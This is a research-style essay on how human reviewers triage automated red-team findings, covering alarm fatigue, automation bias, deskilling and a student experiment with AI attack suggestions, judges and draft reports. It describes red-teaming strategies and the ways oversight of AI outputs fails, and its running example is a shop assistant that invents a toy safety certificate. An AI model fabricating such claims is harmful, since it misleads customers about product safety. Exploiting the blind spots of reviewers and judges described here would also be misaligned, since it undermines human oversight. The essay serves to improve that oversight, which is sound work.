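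The most worrying result for red-teaming is that people are most likely to miss the rarest types of target. Players of a baggage-screening game searched for 78 forbidden items, 30 of which each appeared less than 0.15% of the time. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found these rare items 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014), the paper behind that summary, reports that detection fell steeply and regularly with the logarithm of an item's frequency. Reviewers could therefore easily miss an unusual failure even when their queue contains plenty of real ones. If 80 of the shop's 85 failures are insults, the reviewer gets into the habit of looking for insults.

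### When skipping an alarm is reasonable

A slow or missing response isn't always a lapse. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, use a standard rule for deciding when an alert is worth pursuing. If a false alarm costs *C*<sub>FP</sub> and a missed attack costs *C*<sub>FN</sub>, people should act when the probability of an attack is at least

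*t*\* = *C*<sub>FP</sub> / (*C*<sub>FP</sub> + *C*<sub>FN</sub>)

If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, a reply is worth reading only if it has at least a 9.1% chance of being a real failure. Only 6.7% of the replies in the shop's long queue are real failures, so a reviewer who knew nothing else about a reply would be right to skip it. Reading the whole queue would waste 1,188 units of effort to prevent 850 units of harm. If a miss is twenty times as bad, the threshold falls to 4.8% and the reviewer should read everything. The reviewer's attention is the same in both cases, so a low reading rate doesn't prove fatigue.

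People usually know more about an alarm than that it has gone off. HealthDay's *Chronic Alarm Fatigue Key Determinant of Response Time* (2017) reports that nurses in the 2017 hospital study reached the 50 critical alarms in about a minute on average, although typical alarms waited far longer. This looks more like good prioritising than general numbness to alarms. Such prioritising depends on information that separates urgent alarms from the rest. In the 2015 study, the message sent to a nurse's phone gave only the room number and the word "monitor". An automated judge that gives a reason for its flag, such as "certificate not in database", lets a reviewer prioritise in a way that a flag alone does not.

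Researchers also have no settled way to tell whether people ignore alarms because it is sensible to do so or because they are fatigued. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* notes that researchers have not agreed on how to measure alarm fatigue or established how strongly it depends on the number of alarms. The hospital studies of response times show that staff often respond late, but their evidence about the reasons is weaker.

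### How far this applies to red-team triage

Some conditions in Layman and Roden's study also apply to AI red-teaming. Queues of flagged outputs often contain a high proportion of false alarms, and they are full of near-copies. Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* describes reviewers facing several hundred automated findings at once, some caused by scoring errors. Reviewers may also get as little feedback as the study's participants did, because nobody may ever discover that they dismissed a real failure.

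Reviewing red-team transcripts is rarely as urgent as answering a hospital alarm, because a transcript can usually wait until the next day, while a patient may die if an alarm goes unanswered. Response time, the main outcome in the hospital films, therefore matters much less in red-teaming than the share of real failures that reviewers dismiss, which was not measured in those films.

Reviewers can also look at a transcript more than once. In Fleck and Mitroff's experiment, the picture vanished when the participant answered, typically in under three seconds. A transcript stays on the screen for as long as the reviewer wants and remains in the log afterwards. In this respect, reviewing is more like reading medical scans, which *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* contrasts with watching for brief signals. Radiologists typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray, and Fleck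 and Mitroff cite a 2003 study that found no prevalence effect on radiologists' accuracy. But a second chance helps only if something prompts the reviewer to take it, and someone who passed a polite reply without noticing the odd certificate number has no reason to open it again.

None of these experiments tested people who review AI outputs, so the size of any effect there is unknown. But an effect in the same direction is plausible enough to matter when a team sets its judge's threshold. Suppose a judge forwards 85 of 100 real failures in a long queue, and the reviewer catches 69% of them, as the participants who couldn't correct themselves did when tools were rarest. The team gets about 59 findings. If a stricter judge forwards only 75 failures, but in a short queue where the reviewer catches 90%, the team gets about 68. Whether the stricter setting is better depends on the reviewer's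 hit rate in each queue, which the team can estimate by secretly adding known failures to both.

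## How reliance on automation weakens checking and skill

Suppose the online shop replaces its noisy judge with a much better one, and after a few months its reviewers have stopped disputing its verdicts. One reviewer no longer reads any of the replies that the judge passes. If some of those replies should still be checked, this is automation complacency, which means checking an automated system too little because it usually works. Another reviewer opens a reply that the judge has marked "certificate genuine", sees that the number has a digit too many, and accepts the verdict anyway. This is automation bias, which means following an automated recommendation despite available evidence that it is wrong. A colleague who used to write attacks has lost the skill through disuse, and can't think how to begin one when the generator is out of order.

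Complacency, automation bias and skill loss can each occur without the others. A reviewer can check every reply and still accept wrong verdicts, or check too little for years and still be able to check well when asked. Researchers have produced complacency and automation bias in the laboratory since the 1990s, but the evidence that AI erodes skill is recent and contradictory.

### Complacency

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people fly a simulated aircraft on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. The participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the aircraft for system malfunctions, and they had to notice the ones it missed. For some participants, the routine caught a fixed share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share switched between low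 and high every ten minutes.

After about 20 minutes, people using an automated routine with constant reliability were much worse at noticing its failures than people using one whose reliability varied. High reliability can't fully explain this, because the constant group included people whose routine was consistently poor. A more likely explanation is that constant reliability lets people decide how much attention the routine needs and then stop reconsidering. When reliability varies, they have to keep watching to know how far to trust the routine. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* reproduces this difference in a simulation, along with the improvement that follows when people occasionally do the task themselves.

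An automated judge is usually steady in this sense, since a team may run the same model with the same rubric for weeks. Nothing prompts the reviewers to reconsider how much they rely on it, even if the shop has updated its assistant and the judge is worse at detecting the new version's failures.

When monitoring was their only task, the participants caught failures efficiently however reliable the routine was. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, found the same pattern across the research they reviewed. Complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice doesn't remove it. A reviewer whose only task is to spot-check the judge might therefore do it well, at least for the length of a laboratory session. A reviewer who also has to clear a queue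 and write a report is more like the simulator participants who had to divide their attention between tasks.

Extremely reliable automation may weaken checking even more. According to *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, operators of systems that fail once in ten million hours tend to underestimate the chance of an error and trust the system too much. Automated judges fail far more often, but reviewers rarely see their misses, so they may think the judges are more dependable than they are.

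### When rare checking is reasonable

In 2000 Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki, who study how people supervise machines, objected that missing a failure in experiments like these doesn't prove that a person was complacent, meaning that they checked too little. Someone with several things to watch should check each one only as often as its failures justify, which for a reliable system is not often. Even a person who divides their attention perfectly will sometimes be looking elsewhere when that system fails.

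The shop's original judge passed 8,727 replies in the overnight run, and 15 of them were real failures. At two minutes a reply, a reviewer reading the passed replies at random would need about 19 hours on average to find one failure. The same reviewer would find one every half-hour in the flagged queue, so it makes sense to finish the queue first. A reviewer who spent 19 hours reading 582 of the passed replies would still have more than a one-in-three chance of finding none of the 15 failures, so missing them would not make the reviewer complacent.

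To show that a person checks too rarely, we need to know how often they check, how often the system fails, how long a check takes, and how much harm a missed failure does. They check too rarely if one more check would, on average, prevent enough harm to justify the time it takes. In the shop's case, more reading is worthwhile if finding a failure is worth more than 19 hours of a reviewer's time. Finding an invented safety certificate for a toddler's toy is probably worth that much, but finding a clumsy joke about tea towels isn't. The reviewer also has to read some of the passed replies to estimate the failure rate, so reading none of them is hard to defend.

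*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* applies this kind of standard to earlier data from a flight simulation. In the model, the best rate of checking did not depend on the automation's reliability. People with steady, highly reliable automation divided their attention less efficiently than the others, but they became more efficient over time. If growing trust had made them complacent, they should have become less efficient.

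A 2008 experiment by Elin Bahner and colleagues gives stronger evidence of complacency because it recorded which information participants checked. An automated aid diagnosed faults in a simulated life-support system, and participants could open other readings to verify each diagnosis. They opened fewer readings than verification required. A red team could collect similar evidence by having its review software log whether anyone opened the certificate database before accepting the judge's verdict.

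### Accepting wrong advice

Automation bias can lead a person to make two kinds of error. An omission error is missing a problem because the aid didn't mention it, and a commission error is following the aid's recommendation despite better evidence against it. Omission errors overlap with complacency, since someone who isn't checking will miss whatever the aid misses. Commission errors are easier to distinguish from complacency because the person acts on the wrong advice.

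*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who performed a simulated flight task with and without a computerised aid. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, gives details of what appears to be the same experiment. Eighty students kept a moving target centred with a joystick, watched gauges, and pressed a button as they passed points on a map. Half had an aid that announced events and recommended responses. The experimenters told them that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and the map were always right.

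Each student met 100 events. For those who had the aid, it stayed silent on six and gave the wrong instruction on another six.

| What the aid did | Events | Handled correctly with the aid | Handled correctly without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave correct advice | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Stayed silent | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Gave wrong advice | 6 | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The figure of about 6 follows from the report's totals. In the report, any response to a silent event counted as correct, because it showed that the student had noticed the event.

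With the aid, students missed an average of 2.4 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.2 without it. They also followed an average of 3.9 of the six wrong instructions. Only one student followed none of them, and 23% followed all six. Students relied on the aid this much even though they underestimated it, guessing on average that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%. Reviewers who are told that a judge makes mistakes, and even believe it, may still not check its work.

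The aid still raised the overall score by five points, because it helped a little on 88 events and hurt on only 12. If the students' success rates had stayed the same, it would have stopped helping once it failed on about one event in five. The students might well have relied less on a worse aid, but this estimate is fairly close to an older one. According to *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, people may do worse with an aid than without one when its reliability falls below about 70–75%. Both estimates count all errors equally. If one missed event is much worse than the rest, an aid can improve the average score and still do more harm than good.

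The students had little training in the task, whereas *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested 27 radiologists. They rated mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a breast scan looks, and a supposed AI system suggested a rating for each. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

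| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made a large difference when the suggestion was wrong but almost none when it was right. The inexperienced radiologists were the most likely to follow a suggestion that a scan was more suspicious than it was. Even the very experienced group got fewer than half of the ratings right after a wrong suggestion. Diagnostic Imaging notes that the experiment had no comparison with radiologists working without the system, so some of those mammograms may have been harder to rate.

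A later pilot study, described in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, did include that comparison. Yan Chen's team had ten people read 60 cases without help, then again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. In the 14 cases where the tool missed the cancer, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the tool. Eye-tracking showed that their fixations on these cases were also slightly less frequent with the tool (0.44 a second, compared with 0.47 unaided) and slightly shorter (0.54 seconds, compared with 0.56).

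The tool's false alarms, by contrast, did not make the readers less accurate. In the 14 cases where it marked something harmless, the readers correctly dismissed 39%, up from 21% without it. They could examine a marked spot and disagree, but they had no mark to direct them to the cancers the tool had missed. A red team's reviewers are in the same position with the judge's verdicts. They can examine and reject a wrong flag, but a failure that the judge has passed has no flag to distinguish it from the harmless replies.

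These experiments contained many more AI errors than a good tool would make in practice. They measure what happens when the tool is wrong, not whether it helps overall. In a large Swedish trial, AI-supported screening caught more cancers than screening without AI.

### Bainbridge's argument

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made the classic argument about skill in her 1983 article *Ironies of Automation*. Designers automate whatever they can and leave people the rest. According to Bainbridge, quoted in *Performance Monitoring Applied to System Supervision*, this leaves operators with two kinds of task, monitoring the system and taking over from it.

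Automation leaves the hardest cases to people, who usually have to take over when something unusual has happened, so they need more skill than the job used to require. But automation also takes away their practice. Skill fades without use, and people learn how a process behaves mainly by controlling it and seeing the results.

Designers install an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, but then ask the operator to check that it is doing the job well. Bainbridge adds that even motivated people can't watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens.

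The damage may also take a generation to appear. The first people to supervise an automated plant used to run it by hand, and they draw on that experience, which their successors won't have. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may require the greatest investment in training.

Losing a skill to automation matters only if people still need to use it. Pocket calculators have probably made people worse at long division, but few need to do it in an emergency. Red teams need people even when their generators are working, because each generator searches for some kinds of failure and not others, and somebody has to cover the rest. Breakdowns are less of a problem for a red team than for a pilot, because a red team can usually wait for somebody to fix the generator.

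Some of Bainbridge's predictions have come true elsewhere. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes a 2018 study of accountants who had used an automated system for more than ten years. When they lost it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. The same article covers a randomised trial of learning at Anthropic, in which 52 software engineers did a basic coding task, half of them with an AI assistant, and then took a quiz about it. The assisted half averaged 50%, compared with 67% for the rest, and did particularly badly on questions about diagnosing errors. The result is worrying for any job in which newcomers inspect work they have never done themselves, although the quiz covered only one task.

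### The colonoscopy studies

Most of the direct evidence on whether AI erodes experts' skill comes from studies of colonoscopy, where AI software marks possible polyps on the doctor's screen. Researchers track the adenoma detection rate, which is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancer).

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres. All had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years' experience. The centres introduced AI in late 2021 and used it on some days but not others. In the three months before AI arrived, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, they found adenomas in 22.4% of the 648 colonoscopies they did without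 AI, a drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The 734 colonoscopies done with AI in the later period had a detection rate of 25.3%. AI seems to have raised detection by three percentage points compared with unaided examinations in the same months, but the rate was still lower than before AI was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some of the benefit in randomised trials of AI could come from doctors doing worse than usual in the unaided group.

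The study was observational, so something else could have caused the drop. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, and the centres filled the gap from their waiting lists. Colonoscopies rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, so the patients were different and the doctors may have been more hurried. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but they had no record of how long the doctors spent looking. Rates fell most at the two centres where they had been highest, as expected if those high rates were partly luck. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

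Even if AI did cause the drop, the doctors may not have lost skill. They kept doing unaided colonoscopies throughout, so they had little chance to get out of practice. Budzyń and colleagues argue that time alone didn't explain the result because such experienced doctors' skills were unlikely to change much in a few months, but that is also a reason to doubt that AI exposure eroded them. They propose that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it. This would be closer to complacency that continues when the AI is off, and it might be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

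In a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) distinguish automation bias from "skill reallocation", in which people practise one part of a job less because a tool does it and put more effort into other parts. A doctor might spend less time scanning each frame for polyps and more making sure the camera has covered the whole bowel. They consider this shift safe as long as doctors keep the abilities they need when the AI is absent or wrong. In a reply published with the letters, Budzyń and two co-authors call their study "hypothesis-generating" and ask for rigorous trials.

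A prospective trial has since found no lasting decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. It counted the examinations in which they found a polyp of at least 5 mm, a measure that is easier to record but less well validated than the adenoma detection rate. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) tracked adenoma detection for three years at a centre with AI in half of its examination rooms.

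| Study | When the later unaided examinations took place | Detection without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues, experienced doctors | While AI was in use on other days | 28.4% → 22.4% |
| Pedersen and colleagues, experienced doctors | After AI had gone | 28.3% → 27.2% |
| Pedersen and colleagues, inexperienced doctors | After AI had gone | 31.9% → 36.3% |
| Okumura and colleagues | While AI was in use in other rooms | No decline over three years |

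Neither change in the Norwegian trial was statistically significant. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that AI may reduce unaided detection only while doctors are still using it on other examinations. That would explain the difference between the Polish and Norwegian results, but not why Okumura and colleagues found no decline among doctors who were also still using AI.

Both reassuring studies could have missed a real effect. Doctors tend to improve with practice, which could have hidden some harm from AI over two or three years. The Norwegian result for experienced doctors is also compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%. AI hadn't improved these doctors' detection while they were using it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose skill.

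*Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, calls the Polish result an early signal and points to possible seasonal changes and differences between patients. Given these caveats and the Norwegian and three-year results, it seems doubtful that a few months of using AI makes experts worse. None of these studies followed doctors who had stopped doing unaided examinations altogether, the situation that worried Bainbridge.

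Using AI can also make it harder to see who needs training. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports on a US study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies in which AI raised detection among doctors of every skill level. An editorial on the study warned that AI might hide gaps in trainees' skills, since their results may look fine when they use it.

### When people and automation do better together

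In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and colleagues combined the results of 18 experiments to see how the degree of automation affects performance. The degree is higher if a system does more of the work at a given stage or takes over a later stage. At the shop, an automated judge that highlights certificate numbers helps gather information. One that reports "not in database" analyses the information, one that recommends a verdict helps make the decision, and one that files the finding carries out the decision.

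Higher degrees of automation improved performance and reduced workload while the system worked, but worsened people's performance and their understanding of the situation when it failed. The harm was most likely where automation moved from analysing information to choosing what to do. For a red team, the difference between "not in database" and "real failure, severity high" therefore matters more than it appears to, because a reviewer can accept the second without thinking about the certificate.

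In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone compared human-AI combinations with whichever of the two did better alone. Across 106 experiments, the combinations did worse by an average of 0.23 standard deviations, although they did better than people working alone. The average loss came from decision-making tasks. Results were better for tasks that involved creating something, but there were far fewer of them.

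The outcome also depended on whether people or the AI performed better alone. Adding the AI improved results by 0.46 standard deviations when people were better, but adding people worsened results by 0.54 when the AI was better. Suppose an automated judge is right about 90 replies in 100, and a human reviewer overrules it on 20 of them. If six of these changes correct an error and 14 introduce one, the pair gets 82 right. When verdicts are yes or no, a reviewer improves on the judge only if more than half of the reviewer's changes are correct.

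The experiments dated from 2020 to mid-2023, before today's models, so the averages may have changed. But as AI gets better at a decision, there are still fewer errors for people to correct and more correct answers for them to wrongly overrule.

### What to expect from people who only review attacks

Nobody appears to have studied red-teamers as they moved from writing attacks to only reviewing them, so any conclusions about them from these findings are predictions, some better supported than others.

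Reviewers will probably accept some wrong verdicts they could have caught, especially if they see the verdict before they read the reply. Students and radiologists both did this, and the less experienced radiologists did it more. The effect should be larger when the automated judge wrongly passes a reply than when it wrongly flags one, as it was for the mammogram readers in Chen's study.

Over time, reviewers with other work to do will probably also check fewer of the replies the judge has passed, particularly if its error rate is steady. Whether this is complacency depends on what the team stands to lose.

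Vaccaro and colleagues' results suggest that the same reviewer could hinder the team on one kind of failure and be essential on another. A reviewer who often overrules the automated judge on insults will make the results worse if the judge recognises insults better than people do. But the team gains from the reviewer's judgment on certificates if people are better at noticing that one looks wrong. An overall accuracy figure could hide both effects because insults are so much more common.

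The prediction about skill is the least certain. People who stop writing attacks will probably get slower and less inventive at it, as the accountants did at their routine tasks, but this may take years and might not matter if generators do that work better. Losing what people learn from writing attacks is a greater concern. Someone who has spent an afternoon pressing a chatbot for proof that a toy is safe knows how it behaves just before it makes something up. Reviewing may teach some of this too, and reviewers see far more conversations than they could hold themselves. But they see only the conversations the generator started, and the judge has usually labelled them already.

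Experienced red-teamers may show little decline for a while because they can still draw on their past practice at writing attacks. If Bainbridge was right about successive generations, the difference will be clearest in people who join the team after everyone has stopped writing attacks. Their work could look good as long as the failures are ones the judge can already detect.

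## What happened when testers were given AI suggestions, verdicts and draft reports

In February 2026, 71 students at a US university tried to make a shopping assistant misbehave, once with AI help and once without. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment, the most direct test so far of how AI help changes a red-teamer's work.

Most of the students had never done red-teaming. They had 12 minutes with an AI assistant and 12 minutes without it to find as many failures as they could. To balance the effects of practice, 35 started without AI and 36 with it. The assistant was built on Google's Gemini 2.5 and answered in three to five sentences. Students chose the products and the kinds of failure to look for, sent their attacks, read the replies and submitted reports.

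In the AI condition, students had three aids, all running on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The first suggested three attacks at a time, each with a named strategy and a short reason, and students could send, edit or ignore them. One strategy was to demand certificates or test results that the assistant couldn't have, which could well have exposed the online shop's invented toy certificate. The second was an automated judge that gave a verdict after each conversation on whether the assistant had failed, in which of eight ways and how seriously. The third turned the conversation and the verdict into a draft report of three or four sentences.

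| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks sent | 248 | 310 |
| Attacks counted as successes | 11 | 51 |
| Success rate, averaged over students | 4.0% | 14.2% |
| Students with at least one success | 9 | 32 |
| Different strategies per student, mean | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| Replies rated high or critical in severity | 14% | 43% |
| Length of report, median | 16 words | 52 words |

Thirty students had a higher success rate with AI and six had a lower one. The other 35 had no success in either condition.

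### What counted as a success

No independent expert checked whether the attacks had worked. An attack counted as a success if the student's notes and report implied that it had worked. Another model, GPT-5.2, extracted the student's conclusion from these texts, under instructions not to judge the assistant's reply.

However, students in the AI condition submitted 150 of 160 draft reports unedited. The 14.2% therefore depends partly on text that one model wrote and another model read, while the 4.0% depends on short reports that students wrote themselves. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the aids may have changed how students interpreted the replies as well as which attacks they sent. They suggest that future studies have experts judge the conversations without knowing which condition each came from.

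Attacks that students wrote themselves succeeded 12.9% of the time in the AI condition, roughly three times the 4.4% rate without AI. Attacks suggested by the AI succeeded 19.1% of the time, but the difference between suggested and self-written attacks in the AI condition could be due to chance.

Students may have learned from the suggestions, and some said they had. Those who kept writing their own attacks may also have been more capable. But the verdicts and drafts could have led students to count more replies as failures. Every student had either all three aids or none, so the experiment can't separate these explanations.

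An older experiment gives better evidence that suggestions can produce real successes. In *Models in the Loop*, Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues (2021) paid crowdworkers to write questions about Wikipedia passages, with a bonus for each question that a question-answering model got wrong. They randomly assigned workers to write with or without AI suggestions, and a separate group of workers checked the questions and answers. Without suggestions, 1.86% of the questions were valid and fooled the model. With suggested questions, the figure was between 2.25% and 6.30%, depending on how the researchers produced and selected the suggestions. It reached 9.53% when software also suggested the answers.

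The highest rates came from suggestions that the target model had already answered badly, so the software had done some of the searching in advance. Checking an answer against a Wikipedia passage is also easier than deciding whether a shopping recommendation is dangerous. *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022) measured time instead, and found that contractors using a software tool took an average of 13 minutes to find a failure in a classifier, compared with 20 minutes without it.

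Together, these results make it likely that the suggestions helped the students find some real failures, but how much they helped is much less certain.

### Wider searches and borrowed ideas

The students tried more strategies with AI help, but they also sent 25% more attacks. They covered about 0.76 strategies per attack with AI and 0.72 without it, so much of the increase may come from the extra attacks. The number of failure types each student targeted rose only slightly, from 2.4 to 2.6.

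As a group, the students used every strategy and found every failure type on the researchers' lists, both with and without AI help. AI help could hardly have added a new category, because the lists were fixed and a classifier put any attack without a recognisable strategy under "Other". The experiment doesn't show whether AI help makes people more or less likely to discover a novel failure.

AI might help a small team more than a class of 71. The median number of students who tried each strategy was 10 without AI and 21.5 with it. In a random group of five students, the chance that at least one had tried a strategy of median popularity would have been about 54% without AI and 85% with it.

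In the survey afterwards, 24 students said the suggestions had helped them consider attacks they might not have imagined. Six described anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first idea one sees. One student's own attacks soon "followed a similar style" to the AI's, and another wondered whether seeing examples early "might have constrained my thought process". The survey didn't ask about anchoring directly, and people may not notice it in themselves, so more than six students could have been affected.

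Learning and anchoring are hard to tell apart in a 12-minute session. A student who copies a strategy that works has learned something, but may also have stopped looking for others. Feffer and colleagues found that instructions for human red-teamers sometimes suggest strategies and topics, so anchoring can also begin before anyone uses an AI aid.

If everyone on a team uses the same AI aid, their attacks could become more alike. The results of *Exploring Empty Spaces* (2024) are somewhat reassuring. Eighteen professional red-teamers used three AI methods to add variations to a collection of attacks, and each person generally filled different gaps in it. They produced 1,218 new attacks, about 68 each, and discarded an average of about three per person. However, some found the AI's output repetitive, nobody worked without AI for comparison, and the attacks weren't run against a target model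 during the study.

Deng, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaTeaming*, watched 11 industry practitioners use suggestions in a different way. The practitioners described an imaginary user, software rewrote attacks from that person's point of view, and all the practitioners then edited the results. Several valued the suggestions mainly for helping them when they were stuck, and some used them to think of contexts the AI hadn't mentioned. One noticed that most of the rewritten attacks sounded like outsiders describing a group rather than members of it.

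Practitioners who made more edits had more successes (a correlation of 0.79), while those who wrote more personas had fewer (−0.68). Deng and colleagues conclude that continuing to work on an attack is more productive than writing another persona. But every edit is also another chance to succeed, which could explain the first correlation. The paper also reports no successes for one participant but elsewhere describes that person getting past the model's safeguards, and with only 11 people, an error in one record could affect the results.

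The practitioners always completed a session without AI help first, so practice may have contributed to their results. They also had about 30 minutes with the persona tool and already did this kind of work. By contrast, 33 of the 71 students used only suggested attacks in the AI condition. It seems plausible that people with more time and experience treat a suggestion as a starting point, while hurried beginners simply send it.

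More activity doesn't always bring more findings. In *Vipera* (2025), 24 people, mostly students, looked for faults and biases in an image generator. Unlike Park and colleagues, the researchers tested AI suggestions separately from another aid, a diagram of what the images contained. With suggestions, participants tried more prompts and checked the images against more criteria, about four-fifths of which the AI wrote. But they bookmarked fewer charts or images as evidence, 0.9 or 0.8 per prompt compared with 1.2 without suggestions.

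Everyone used the version without suggestions first, so they may have found the obvious faults before they had the AI's help. One expert was still glad of that order. The expert said that if the AI version had come first, they would probably have relied on its guidance and missed what they learned from looking at the images.

### Agreement with the AI's verdicts

In Park and colleagues' experiment, the automated judge flagged 275 of the 310 replies. The students gave the same failure category as the judge for 264 of these (96%) and the same severity rating for 222 (81%). At first sight, the students seem to have accepted nearly everything the judge flagged.

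But only 51 attacks counted as successes, so at most 19% of the judge's 275 flags were correct by that measure. If the students had accepted every flag as a real failure, their success rate would have been at least 89%.

The paper doesn't explain how these figures fit together, and the draft reports make them harder to reconcile. The judge passed only 35 replies. If each report covered one reply, at least 125 of the 160 reports concerned flagged replies, and students left at least 115 of those unedited. The drafts were supposed to follow the judge's verdict, so these unedited reports should have described failures, yet at least 64 of them can't have counted as successes.

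The students' categories and severity ratings may have described the attack instead of the reply. A student who asked for a dangerous product might have chosen "Safety" and "High" even if the assistant refused. This explanation fits the results from the condition without AI, where students rated 35 replies high or critical but recorded only 11 successes. It doesn't explain why the judge flagged so many replies, so it remains unclear how the 275 flags relate to the 51 successes.

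If that explanation is right, the 96% agreement is weak evidence of deference, because the student and the judge were both naming the subject of the same conversation. Even if the categories describe real failures, people will often agree with a judge that is right. The jump in severe ratings is also ambiguous, because the attacks may have exposed more serious failures or the students may have adopted the judge's ratings.

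To measure deference, researchers need to know how people would label the same material without seeing the AI's answer. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports an experiment in which 410 people labelled excerpts from community conversations on subjects such as vaccination, some with labels suggested by a language model and others without. The suggestions significantly shifted which labels people chose and made them more confident, but didn't save them time.

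When Schroeder and colleagues then used the AI-influenced labels to evaluate the model, its measured performance improved. A red team could similarly overestimate its automated judge's accuracy by testing it against reviewers who had already seen its verdicts, because the judge would have influenced the labels used to test it.

The unedited drafts are better evidence that the students in Park and colleagues' study thought less about their reports. One student said that with AI "i didn't spend much time actually thinking about it". But the students were racing to find failures, so they also had a reason not to spend time rewriting an adequate draft. Some found the AI judge useful for catching safety problems they would have missed, while others complained that it flagged harmless replies.

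In the image experiment, every version of *Vipera* used a language model to label the images. Many participants noticed wrong labels, but only about half of them tried to correct any, and many ended up trusting the wrong results. This resembles the automation bias of the students and radiologists who followed bad advice in other experiments, except that here people had already recognised the mistake.

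### Help with thinking and thinking done for you

Park and colleagues distinguish between AI help that gives people material to reason with and help that does part of the reasoning for them. When AI suggests an attack, the tester still has to decide whether to pursue it and what the reply means. A verdict or draft report is already a conclusion that the tester only has to accept or reject, so they can make the final decision while doing little of the thinking behind it.

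Research on checking AI answers gives this distinction some support. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people accepted more of an AI's answers when they had an AI-written explanation, and fewer when they had passages extracted from the source document. But people who had the passages tended to trust the AI too little. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters who saw an AI's judgment together with its evidence and reasoning did worse than unaided raters when the AI was wrong. Adding evidence to a verdict may not be enough to make people question it.

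The distinction also depends on how people use the aids. The 33 students who used only suggested attacks relied on the AI for most of the thinking about what to try. Park and colleagues tested all three aids together, so they can't show that the verdicts and drafts displaced more judgment than the suggestions did. Testing each aid with a separate group would answer that question.

### What practitioners wanted from the results

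Park and colleagues also interviewed four people who evaluate AI systems or oversee that work, all of whom worked at or with the same e-commerce platform. In sessions of about an hour, the practitioners tried the tools and examined the students' results on a dashboard.

They wanted to know what the testers had covered as well as what they had found. A strategy that nobody tried and one that failed fifty times both produce no findings, but only the second is evidence about how the assistant behaves. One of them looked first at severity, another at the most common type of failure, and a third at privacy, fairness and policy problems, however rare. An automated judge that inflates severity ratings will therefore change what the first person works on.

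Another request was for a way to repeat a successful attack under the same conditions after a repair. That requires the full conversation and its context, which don't fit in a three-sentence report.

The practitioners also wanted checks on the AI aids. They asked when the attack strategies were last updated and whether they reflected current methods. One worried that suggested attacks would "converge upon averages". Another said of the change in the work, "Our jobs are to manage the red teaming agents."

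Park and colleagues recommend recording which parts of a finding the AI produced, what the tester accepted or changed, and which versions of the target and the aids were in use. Without the version numbers, a team that later sees fewer failures can't tell whether the target has improved or only the judge has changed.

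## How a flagged output becomes an accepted finding

Suppose the online shop's automated judge flags the reply that cites a safety certificate for the wooden toy. Before anyone repairs the assistant, the team has to confirm that the certificate is fake, that the assistant rather than the test set-up is at fault, and that the reply breaks a rule. The team also has to judge how serious the problem is. Software can do much of this work, but it makes different mistakes at each step.

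### Reproducing the failure and ruling out the test

The reviewer starts by sending the same conversation to the same version of the assistant several more times, because a language model can answer one question in many ways. Software can do this unaided. The likely mistake is to close the case when the failure doesn't recur. If the assistant invents a certificate in one reply out of 50, there is an 82% chance that ten repeats won't reproduce it. The original failure is still recorded in the log, so the repeats mainly help estimate how often it happens.

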